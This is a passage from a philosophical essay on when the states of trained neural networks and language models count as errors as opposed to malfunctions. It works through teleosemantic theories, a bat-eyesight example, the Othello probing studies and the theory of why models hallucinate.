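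James Diacoumis, whose comment on an earlier post prompted Demski's discussion, proposes that a state has content if it has the right causal role between a mechanism that produces it and one that uses it, whether or not either mechanism has a history. This would distinguish Swampman from the gas, because only Swampman's brain contains such mechanisms. But then present structure alone has to determine what each mechanism is supposed to do, even when it fails to do it.

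Structure can be grounds for calling a part faulty, but only if enough of the structure is intact. If one valve of Swampman's heart is torn, the hypothesis that the heart is for pumping still explains most of its features, so we can call the heart faulty. If the lightning had produced only a shapeless lump of heart muscle, nothing about it would indicate that it was supposed to pump. An ordinary heart keeps its function however badly damaged it is, because that function comes from a history of selection.

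### Weights that nobody trained

The machine counterpart of Swampman is an untrained network whose weights exactly match those of a trained one. For a network with a billion weights, a match by chance would be as miraculous as Swampman. But a network with ten weights, each either 0 or 1, has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so weights chosen at random have a one in 1,024 chance of matching those of a given trained network. Anyone with a computer could produce such duplicates in a moment.

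This weakens Papineau's reply, since these duplicates are real and a theory of representation in machines ought to cover them. He could answer that such small networks are too simple to represent anything, trained or not. That may be true, but then they would fail to represent because they are simple, not because they lack a history.

An untrained network is a genuine counterpart only if it arises by chance, without anyone choosing it for what it does. A copy of a trained network's file does not qualify. It inherits the original's history, because its weights are what they are as a result of the original's success. A network also does not qualify if someone generates random networks until one works and keeps that one. She has selected it from a population, which is closer to natural selection than gradient training is.

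Such a network has no functions on Garson's or Shea's view. If the farmer starts using it to count horses, the network and the parts that contribute to the counting immediately acquire deployment functions. If she keeps it because it counts well, it also begins to acquire a history that Shea might accept as a basis for functions. On the structural reading, it had the same content as its trained twin from the start, if it is complex enough to have any.

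Since the twins have the same weights, every experiment on their internal workings would give the same results. If history determines content, no such experiment could show whether a network's states represent anything unless we also knew where its weights came from. This is rarely a practical problem for actual systems, because we know they were trained. But training rewards many things, and we may know far less about which of them explains a particular state.

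### Whether software can malfunction

A trained network runs as software, and some philosophers argue that software cannot break the way a heart can. In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero distinguish two ways for an artefact to go wrong. It *dysfunctions* if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and it *misfunctions* if it has unwanted side effects, though it may still do what it is supposed to do. A hammer can dysfunction because its handle has cracked, even if the design is good. They argue that software can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction. A program doesn't wear out, and all correct copies contain the same instructions, so if one copy fails, the fault must lie in the design or in the machine running it.

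de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction*, examine the related argument that every software failure is a design error for which software engineers are to blame. They say it presupposes that software is self-contained and that it fixes the behaviour of the machines on which it runs. Modern software and computers are too complex for either to be true, and there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

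The tiny network trained on horses on grass and other animals indoors has the same problem. Its weights of 0.45 and 0.55 give a cow on grass a score of 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5. If another computer saves memory by rounding both weights to 0.5, the cow scores exactly 0.5 and the network no longer calls it a horse. So the weights file alone does not determine whether the mistake occurs. The first computer did not malfunction, since it calculated the score correctly.

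Some failures of trained networks are malfunctions on any view. If a copying fault changes one weight and the copy then fails on photographs that the original handles well, the copy is defective in the way a cracked hammer is. H's response to cows at night is different, because every copy responds the same way and no weight has changed since training ended. If this is a design error, it is not an error in designing the weights, since nobody designed them. The engineers chose the photographs, the labels and the loss, and perhaps they should have checked the labels, but whether H was wrong about the cow is a separate question.

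Trained networks also differ from animals in whether a part can be defective from the start. A baby's heart that has never pumped properly is still supposed to pump, because its ancestors' hearts did. If a part of a newly trained network has never contributed to anything, there are usually no earlier parts of its kind from which it could have inherited a function. On the accounts that rely on training history, and apparently on Williams's as well, such a part has no function and so is not malfunctioning, though the network as a whole may fail at what people want from it.

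## What the states of a language model are about

When a network labels a cow as a horse, we can check the label by looking at the animal. It is harder to say what would make a state of a *language model* wrong, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train language models largely on text, so their internal states might be about the things the text describes, the people who wrote it, or only the words. We have to settle this before we can call a state wrong, because a state that is correct about the words could still be false about the world.

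A language model's basic task is to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. It turns the tokens it has received into *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers. These pass through many layers, which produce a probability for each possible next token. The first stage of training, called *pretraining*, adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable.

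### One prompt and three contents

Suppose we give a model the prompt "When it comes to eyesight, bats are". Bats can see, but many people believe they are blind. Imagine that 1,000 sentences in the training text begin with these words, and that the next word is "blind" in 700 and "sighted" in 300. Let B be the activation pattern that the prompt produces and that makes "blind" the most probable next word. The table gives three contents that B might have.

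| If B means... | What decides whether it is correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "the next word here is usually 'blind'" | The words in the training text | Correct |
| "people think that bats are blind" | What people believe | Correct |
| "bats are blind" | The eyesight of bats | False |

B has the same causes and the same effect on the output in every row, and nothing in the model is broken. A user who wanted to learn about bats will be misled whatever B is about. But if B is about words or beliefs, B is correct, and the model has only failed to do what the user wanted.

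What people write can also differ from what they believe. Suppose only 250 of the 700 writers who wrote "blind" believed it, and the other 450 were repeating the myth to correct it. Counting the 300 who wrote "sighted", 750 of the 1,000 writers would know that bats can see. B would still be correct about the words but wrong about what most of these writers believe.

### How text might connect a model to bats

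Doubts about whether a machine's symbols can be about anything are older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, since every definition would lead only to more unknown characters. In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 version, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts sending replies of its own. The castaways may take its messages to be about coconuts, but the octopus has only ever dealt with signals.

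Coelho Mollo and Millière call the same difficulty for language models the vector grounding problem, and they think some models overcome it. The problem concerns *referential grounding*, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about. Connecting the word "bat" to a stored picture of a bat would not be enough, because something would still have to connect the picture to bats. Their claim is only about content, so a model could have states about bats without understanding anything or having a mind.

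They draw two conditions from teleosemantics:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, because causes connect the two.
2. Selection or learning has given the state the function of carrying that information.

They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People see bats and write about them, and their writing affects the model's weights. Humans rely on similar chains. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it.

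This is a good answer to the claim that a model can't be connected to anything it has not encountered. But it doesn't settle what B is about, since text also carries information about its writers and about which words go together. In this case the text carries more information about the writers than about bats, because bats are not blind and so their blindness can't have led people to write that they are. We therefore need the function in the second condition to determine which of the three contents B has.

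A model that often gives false answers could still meet both conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that what matters is whether a state has the function of carrying information about the world, not how reliably it does so. They compare such states to neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and say these neurons "malfunction, misrepresenting" when they fire without an edge. But their example is an illusion in which even people with healthy brains see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. The neurons have failed to perform their function without being faulty, and the same could be true of B.

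### What predicting text rewards

Pretraining seems to give a model's states only the function of helping to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *proximate* function, and argue that it can serve an *ultimate* function that involves the world. A frog catches small, dark, moving things to get food, and a model might similarly predict words by using states that track what the words describe.

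Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could memorise the descriptions, but it would need less capacity if some of its states tracked the situation and others computed what people would write about it. Training should therefore favour such states, they argue. The best evidence comes from networks trained only on lists of moves in a board game, which develop states that track the position on the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière present this argument more tentatively than their argument about later training, because games have fixed rules and ordinary text mostly does not.

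*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the selection condition, and that a pretrained model's activations represent *co-occurrence statistics*, or facts about which words appear together.

The bat prompt shows why someone might think so. The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "blind" a probability of q and "sighted" a probability of 1 − q, its average loss over the 1,000 sentences is

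L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when q = 0.7. If the model gave "blind" a probability of only 0.01, as a reliable guide to bats might, the loss would be about 3.23, and pretraining would push the probability back up. B persists because it matches the text, and it would also have persisted if bats had been blind. It is therefore hard to see how these sentences could give B the function of matching bats' eyesight.

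But the model may have other states that track facts about bats. Large fruit bats use their eyes to find their way, and a state that tracked this could help predict many other sentences. A state that tracked the kind of writer could also improve the model's predictions on the original 1,000 sentences. If zoologists wrote all 300 that end in "sighted", and earlier sentences made this clear, such a state could reduce the loss almost to zero.

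So the argument from economy may well show that pretraining can produce states about bats, writers and words, but it doesn't show that B is one of the states about bats. A single network might contain one state that is correct about bats' eyesight and another that is correct about what people usually write about it. If the output depended on the second state, the network would print a falsehood without any of its states being false.

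Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a task with its own standard of success. For example, researchers have given models a few colour words, each with the three numbers that specify the colour on a screen, and then asked for the numbers for a new word such as "cyan". The right answer depends on what the colour is like. The weights do not change while the model answers, but some research suggests that models trained to continue sequences can carry out a kind of optimisation as they process the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could select activations for their success at the new task. Even if it does, the task is to produce the numbers that go with the word, and a state about how people pair words with numbers might help the model do this just as well as a state about colours.

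### What human judges reward

Companies usually train a chatbot further, or *fine-tune* it, before releasing it. One method is direct preference optimisation, in which judges compare two answers to the same question. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, while limiting how far the model's behaviour changes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained by judges who care only about truth. States that help the model to give true answers would survive this training because they carry information about the world, and so would acquire the function of carrying it. This is their main argument that language models represent the world, and they think it applies at least to the subjects on which the training emphasised truth. If such training had given B the function of carrying information about bats' eyesight, and B still made "blind" the most probable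 word, B would be false.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning determined whether a model's states have content, since pretraining is what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content doesn't depend on how impressive a system is, since fairly simple animals have states with content. This seems right. Fine-tuning could change what counts as success for a state even if it hardly changed what the model can do.

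Their view does have a strange consequence. They imagine two models with the same weights. One went through pretraining and fine-tuning, while the other had only pretraining and reached those weights by an extraordinary coincidence. On their view, any state that gets its content from fine-tuning in the first model lacks that content in the second. B could therefore be false in one model but not the other, even though both would respond to every prompt in the same way. This is the Swampman problem, except that the second model does have a training history.

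According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the human beliefs expressed in text and in people's judgments of the model's answers. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They choose the true answer in 950 cases and, because they share a popular misconception, the false one in the other 50. A state that tracked the judges' beliefs would differ from one that tracked the truth only in those 50 cases, where it would favour the false answer.

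The judges' misconceptions play the same role as the labeller's mistakes about cows at night. If one of the 50 misconceptions is that bats are blind, fine-tuning will reward B for making "blind" probable and would penalise a state that made "sighted" probable.

The judges were right 950 times, probably because the facts had affected what they believed, so one might argue that their beliefs are only a means by which training responds to the facts. This argument fails for B, because training rewarded B for matching one of the judges' mistakes. It is more plausible for a state that concerns only matters on which the judges were always right, although we would still have to decide whether that state is about the fact or the belief it caused.

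The engineers asked the judges to reward truth, and that purpose would give B a standard that concerns bats. But training rewarded something other than what the engineers intended, just as it did in the case of the farmer who wanted to count horses.

It is easier to argue that a model's states are about the world when its success in training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent models that learn from images, language and the movements of robots. Suppose engineers train such a model to control a robot that puts cups on a shelf, and a sensor in the shelf determines whether it has succeeded. A state that helped by tracking where the cup was could acquire the function of tracking the cup, whatever anyone believed about it. Just attaching a language model to a robot would not be enough. In SayCan, a language model breaks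 spoken instructions down into steps for a robot, but it doesn't learn from the robot's successes and failures, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model's states are about.

### A borrowed connection to the world

Cojocariu objects more broadly that a language model's training connects it to the world through the people who rate its answers. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whether or not anyone notices, whereas training penalizes a chatbot for answering that bats are blind only if a rater marks the answer down. Cojocariu also contrasts this indirect connection with a cat's connection to a mouse it is following, where the cat's body responds to the mouse's position and speed from moment to moment.

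The uranium example shows that some thoughts can be about a thing through a connection borrowed from other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state got its meaning from whether it has meaning without an interpreter. A person's thought about uranium got its meaning through other people, but it has that meaning without anyone interpreting it.

Cojocariu can answer that people who learn about uranium from others already know rocks and metals at first hand and can connect the new word to them. A child likewise meets cats before she learns the word "cat", and connects the word to those encounters. A model trained only on text has had no such encounters. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents a model's states from having content.

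Cojocariu's own theory explains little about error. On his view, the cat's basic connection to the mouse has no content, so it can't be true or false. He therefore isn't claiming that animals have a simple kind of correctness that language models lack. But he does conclude that no evaluation carried out in language can distinguish a real connection to the world from a sufficiently powerful mastery of words. This seems right about B, at least if we look only at its answer to the prompt, which is "blind" on all three contents.

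### Maps that match the text

On Shea's theory, states can also represent by matching the structure of things in the world, as a rat's internal map matches a maze. A language model's vectors for towns, for example, might be arranged like the towns themselves. Such matches are easy to find, so Shea also requires that the system use the match in a way that helps explain how it succeeds at some task.

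The rat's task is to reach food, but it is less clear how a model that deals only in text could have a task that involves the towns themselves. Suppose a popular guidebook puts a village on the wrong side of a river, and most later writers copy the mistake. A model whose internal map contains the same mistake will predict their sentences better than one whose map is accurate, because its map matches the text.

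When writers describe the region accurately, a model's map will match the land if it matches the text, and either match could seem to explain the model's success. To show that the match with the land matters, we would need a task at which the model can succeed only if the land is as its map shows. Giving directions to walkers might be such a task, if engineers trained the model on whether the walkers arrived. A model that handles only text can therefore have a task that involves the world, but predicting text is not an obvious example.

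### Appealing to several theories at once

Philosophers disagree about which theory of content is correct, so an argument that does not depend on any one theory would be useful. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy important conditions from several theories, including informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic ones. If they are right, someone who denies that these models represent anything can't just reject one theory and adopt another.

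But theories that all count a state as a representation can still differ on what it represents. B correlates more closely with the words people write than with bats' eyesight, so a theory based on correlation would probably imply that B is about those words. A theory based on function might imply that it is about whatever the judges rewarded. B could therefore be a representation on every theory but false on only one of them, or on none. Agreement that a state is a representation is better evidence that language models have representations than that they are ever wrong about the world.

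Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether models have beliefs and desires, which they think would require rich plans of action in addition to states with content. They take the behaviour of models in games to suggest that models may have such plans, but they do not find the data decisive. Whether a model has beliefs affects how we describe its errors. If B is a false representation but not a belief, then something in the model misrepresents bats, much as an edge-detecting neuron can misrepresent an edge, but it doesn't follow that the model is mistaken in the way Alice was about her bus.

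### What the printed words mean

Suppose the model prints "blind" after the prompt. The complete sentence, "When it comes to eyesight, bats are blind", is false if its words have their ordinary English meanings. It could be false even if B is only about words. A typesetter who sets the same sentence for a book also produces a false sentence, whatever he thinks about bats and even if he can't read English.

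The words in a model's output might inherit their ordinary meanings from the way people already use them, whether or not the model has anything like a mind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) argued that a word's history can connect a model's use of it to the right thing. For example, "water" refers to H2O because H2O, and not some other liquid that looks the same, played a part in the word's history. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to, so we can't infer the meaning of a model's output directly from the history of its words.

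*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects inherited meaning for another reason. People can use the same expression to refer to different things, as "bats" can refer to animals or sports equipment, and we need to know the speaker's intention to tell which. The paper argues that intentions and similar attitudes are needed to fix the meaning of any expression, and that language models do not have them. One might reply that the mention of eyesight shows that the sentence is about animals, but a defender of the paper could say that it does so only because we assume that someone meant something by the sentence.

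Coelho Mollo and Millière trace the meaning of a model's outputs to its internal states, and they accept that readers could therefore misinterpret those outputs. If B means "people think that bats are blind", someone who reads the output as a claim about bats may have misunderstood it. This is surprising for such a plain sentence. The idea of inherited meaning avoids this result by allowing the sentence to be false while B is correct. It also means that a false answer alone does not show that any internal state of the model is false.

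In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant considers the model as a whole and treats it like a map or a scientific model. He distinguishes three views, on which what such things represent depends on what they resemble, what their users intend, or the norms for using them properly. One of his examples counts against the view based on users' intentions. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels is misusing the map, but it isn't an inaccurate map of Brussels.

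Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts, and that its makers determine which texts belong to it. A model that has only been pretrained might then be a good guide to what people write but a bad choice for someone who wants to know about bats, just as the map of Lisbon is a bad choice in Brussels. If the makers of a chatbot count only true answers as appropriate, the model misrepresents that class when it makes "blind" the most probable word. But that would be an error about which answers are appropriate, by a standard its makers chose.

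### Which errors each view allows

The positions differ on whether B is false and on what would have to change to make it correct or incorrect.

| Position | Is there an error about the bat prompt? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after pretraining | No | If "sighted" usually came next in the text, B would be an error |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after fine-tuning | No, if people believe the myth | If people knew that bats can see, B would be an error |
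| Coelho Mollo and Millière, if fine-tuning gave B the function of tracking bats' eyesight | Yes, B is false | If bats were blind, B would be correct |
| Cojocariu | B can't be wrong about bats | Giving better answers would not be enough to change this |
| Ruyant, if the makers count only true answers as appropriate | Yes, the model misrepresents which text is appropriate | If the makers wanted it to repeat popular beliefs, there would be no error |
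| Inherited linguistic meaning | The printed sentence is false | If bats were blind, the sentence would be true |

The argument for content about words or beliefs seems stronger for B, because training rewarded the model for making "blind" probable. States that helped the model only when they matched the facts may have a different kind of content, even within the same model.

Some states may also have contents for which people have no word. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien", because its training and its conditions of success are so unlike ours. B might represent, for example, what a confident writer with no special knowledge would put next. It would then be correct for the bat prompt as it stands. If B still occurred when the same prompt appeared in a zoology exam, it would be wrong about the kind of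 text the model was continuing, not about bats.

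## Telling error from malfunction inside a trained network

Researchers cannot tell from a printed answer such as "blind" whether any state inside a language model is false, but they can look inside the model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. One common method is to record what activates an internal state and name the state after it, so a state active for pictures of horses is called the "horse" state.

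Wentworth and Petersen (2025) argue in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that this method cannot distinguish a state that has several meanings from one that has a single meaning and is sometimes wrong.

### Two explanations of the same record

Suppose an image network has a state H, like the one in the farmer's network, that is active for horses and also for cows at night. Interpretability researchers call a state *polysemantic* if it has several unrelated meanings. H might be polysemantic, or it might mean only "horse" and be wrong about the cows. Wentworth and Petersen imagine a network that removes noise from pictures. When given a noisy picture of a cow at night, it activates its "horse" state and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A list of everything that activates the state would be the same under either explanation.

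Looking at how the rest of the network uses H can help. Suppose another state, N, is active for cows at night and for submarines, and the network prints "horse" only when H is on and N is off. H's response to a cow at night then doesn't make the network print "horse", and "horse or cow at night" seems a fair description of what H means. If nothing cancels H, the network will label the cow a horse. That could be an error, or the whole network could be sorting pictures into "horse or cow at night" and everything else. So the disjunction problem arises again for the network as a whole.

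A concept can also be active without the network treating anything as an instance of it. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition might be a belief, a goal or a supposition. A language model's "horse" state might similarly be active, without error, when the model processes the sentence "There is no horse in the field".

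### What training preserved

Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training optimised a state to do. If training optimised a state H to be active exactly when a horse is present, then H represents horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and H sometimes responds to cows. This is teleosemantics applied to networks. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think it is the right approach, but thinks it at least addresses misrepresentation, which an approach based on correlations doesn't.

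They do not describe an experiment, but their proposal suggests one in which we switch H off and see how the loss changes on different groups of training pictures. Suppose H is active for 900 horses and 100 cows at night, because the network can't tell them apart in the dark. The network's score is 1 when H is on and 0 when it is off. The loss is again the squared difference between this score and the correct score, which the label determines.

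| Training pictures | Total loss with H on | Total loss with H off |
|---|---|---|
| 900 horses, labelled "horse" | 0 | 900 |
| 100 cows at night, if the labels say "cow" | 100 | 0 |
| 100 cows at night, if the labels say "horse" | 0 | 100 |

If the labels are accurate, H survived training because it responds to horses, despite also responding to cows. That supports reading H as meaning "horse" and being wrong about the cows. If a careless labeller called the cows horses, as in the farmer's case, the case for error is much weaker. Engineers can run this test on a network if they still have the training data, though nobody can run it on a frog's ancestors. The test is only a rough guide, because the loss at the end of training may not reflect how H arose, and switching off a state in a large network can disturb other parts.

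Petersen calls misrepresentation "just a species of malfunctioning" for systems whose function is to represent. He must be using "malfunctioning" to mean any failure to perform a function, since a network with no fault can still misrepresent what a dark picture shows.

### Predictions and later corrections

A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed a different standard, under which H's response to a cow is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a torch would reveal. If the network predicts that a brown coat and black and white patches are equally likely, H may just mean "horse or cow at night". The network is wrong if it confidently predicts a horse and the torch reveals a cow.

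The commenter prefers this standard because we can be wrong about things that never mattered to our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. The standard also allows for uncertainty. If 80 of 100 dark shapes in a field are horses, a network that gives each shape an 80% chance of being a horse has made a good forecast, even for the 20 that are cows.

But a prediction also has content. A network that predicts the next frame of a video might be predicting a horse or only an arrangement of pixels, and we would need a theory of content to tell which. An ordinary classifier of still pictures makes no predictions about what a closer look would reveal. And a false belief can lead to a true prediction. For example, someone who mistakes saccharin for sugar expects a sweet taste and gets one. Failed predictions seem to be good evidence of error, but they do not explain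 what makes something an error.

Another commenter pointed out that past selection may not settle whether responding to a cow at night is an error, because perhaps none of our ancestors ever saw one. The test with H likewise gives no result for cows at night if the training set contained none. The commenter suggested looking at future selection instead. If a friend tells the woman at the fence that the animal has horns and must be a cow, her "horse" state may then stop responding to such cows, in which case it was in error. If it keeps responding because the response is useful, it was a detector of horses or cows at night all along.

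This resembles Buckner's proposal that a state represents whatever it comes to track better as an animal learns. That proposal is harder to apply to a network. Further training with accurate labels would remove H's response to cows, while further training with the careless labeller's labels would preserve it. Whether H is wrong now would then depend on which labels the engineers use later. If they freeze the weights when they release the network, there is no future selection, and H could never be wrong.

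### Reading a board from a network

Experimenters have two main tools. A *probe* is a small program trained to read a variable, such as the position of a game piece, out of a network's activations. An *intervention* changes the activations to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why both matter. On his account, a system represents a feature if:

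1. One of its states carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
4. The state plays a causal role in this behaviour.

A successful probe supports only the first condition, and testing the others requires interventions. Yetman does not settle whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text, so a state could meet all four conditions and we still wouldn't know when it is wrong.

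The best-known experiments concern Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million computer-generated games, each a list of legal but otherwise random moves. They gave the model no board and no rules. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. The model had not simply memorised the games, because when Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate of illegal moves on test games was still only 0.02%.

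They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the model's activations. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes of a model with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, so they repeated the change in the later layers. They then counted the model's errors, meaning the moves it wrongly included or left out given the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. For positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

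If the altered state represents the board, these interventions create errors on purpose. The moves of the game imply a white disc on a certain square, but the state now represents a black one. The cause is a change inside the model, so this is more like the neural accident that makes someone see too many steps than like an optical illusion. (The computer-generated games took place on no physical board, so the target is the position that the moves lead to under the rules.)

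The 1.7% of squares that the probe got wrong without any intervention are harder to interpret. The model's state might have been wrong, or the probe might have misread a correct state or been trained to detect the wrong content.

Some apparent errors may come only from the researcher's choice of label. Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, and these were wrong about more than 20% of squares. In a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour. Yuan and Søgaard report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) that this reduced the error rate of linear probes to less than 10%. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so if we took a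 state that means "mine" to mean "black", it would seem to be wrong about every disc on White's turns.

A probe can also be right when the network is wrong. Baker and colleagues discuss people's tendency to see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose one area of the brain responds differently to faces and to outlets, but the area that receives its signals can only apply a simple rule that classifies some outlets as faces. A powerful probe could find the information that would prevent the mistake, but the brain cannot use it. The person has made an error, although the state the probe examined may have been correct.

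### Different boards with the same legal moves

Li and colleagues measured the success of the original interventions by the model's predictions of legal moves. A state that represented only which moves were legal could have passed this test as well as one that represented the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked at what models learn when given new tasks. They randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each Othello position, trained a model further on a small sample and tested it on other games. A model that used the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the usual design for language models) first trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71.

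They also trained models to output the board itself. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Other tests suggested that the models grouped positions with the same legal moves.

Suppose two positions differ by one disc but allow the same moves, and a model has the same internal state for both. If the state represents the whole board, it must be wrong about at least one of them. This is like Cummins's forced errors, since the model has no way to represent the difference. If the state represents only the legal moves, it is correct about both. Neither case is a malfunction, because the model is doing what training rewarded.

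Vafa and colleagues did not examine the models' internal states, so their results do not show that the board is missing from them. A model might represent the board in a way that helps it predict moves but that further training on a new task fails to exploit. A better test might be to alter a disc that does not affect the next legal moves but will matter a turn later. A corresponding change in the model's later predictions would be evidence that its state represents more of the board than it needs for the next move.

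Yuan and Søgaard are more confident that models learn the board. They retested this on seven language models, partly because they worried that probes can pick up misleading correlations. They compared the models' internal states directly and found them very similar, which they take as stronger evidence than the earlier experiments provided. But all seven models learned from the same kinds of move lists, so they could also have learned similar representations of which moves are legal. When trained on all the computer-generated games, the models made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When asked for two moves in a row, they failed between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time, although two independent 0.1% chances of failure would give only about 0.2%. Their states might contain enough information for the next move but not enough to keep the board up to date, though the cause is unclear.

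### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

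The model predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense and does not depend on distance. For a comparison model with access to the true masses, velocities and positions, they found Newton's law every time.

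Before the further training, the transformer had only predicted positions, so it may have lacked any representation of force rather than having a false theory of gravity. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately without knowing Newton's law, and he was not mistaken about that law merely because he didn't know it.

The further training compared the model's outputs with the true forces, so on a teleosemantic view it could have given those outputs the function of matching the forces. Outputs that didn't match would then be errors but not malfunctions, since no part of the model had broken. The strange formulas describe how these errors vary, which doesn't show that the model contained any of the formulas as a belief about gravity.

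### Invented birthdays

Language models also state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that a language model would get some facts wrong even if its training text contained no falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. A *singleton* is a question that the training data answers exactly once, such as when a certain person was born. If there are many singletons, the data probably leaves many similar questions unanswered. Pretraining also encourages the model to give dates about as often as the training text does. So it will often supply a date for a person whose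 birthday is missing from the data, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Their theorem makes this precise. Let s be the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples N, and let m be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Let δ measure how poorly *calibrated* the model is, meaning roughly how far its probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

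error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of which are singletons, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The error rate will be at least about 18% (0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of this result that did not cover prompts or answers of "I don't know". Not every model has to hallucinate. A model that always answers "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

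The bound applies to any training method, so these false answers are not evidence of a malfunction. They may not even be evidence of a false internal state. Suppose a model has no information about Maria's birthday, gives each date a probability of 1/365 and prints "7 March". The printed answer is almost certainly false, but the state behind it is accurate if it represents only how likely each date is, given the training text. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière's view might allow that fine-tuning for truth gave the state that selects "7 March" the function of matching real birthdays, in which case that state is false.

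Some false answers have other causes. Kalai and colleagues describe a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" from "out of" alone. If it chooses "her mind" with probability p in both cases, its average error rate is ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½, whatever p is. The model has no fault that adjusting its probabilities could repair, because it cannot represent the difference between the prompts. False training text is another cause, and may explain some answers like the one about bats.

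*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, traces some of a model's invented answers to an internal "known entity" signal. This signal normally stops the model from declining to answer, and sometimes it does so when the model doesn't have the answer. Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper by a scientist whose name is familiar to the model but whose papers are not. The signal comes on, and the model makes up a title.

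The signal is false if it means "I have the answer", but true if it means "this name is familiar". Producer-based and consumer-based teleosemantics would probably assign it different meanings, as they do in the frog's case. Neander's producer-based approach supports "familiar", because the part that produces the signal responds to familiar names. Millikan's consumer-based approach supports "I have the answer" if suppressing the refusal helped in training only when the model had the answer, and the signal is then an error without a malfunction. If training also rewarded lucky guesses about familiar names, the signal might not be false even on Millikan's approach.

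### Five wrong labels

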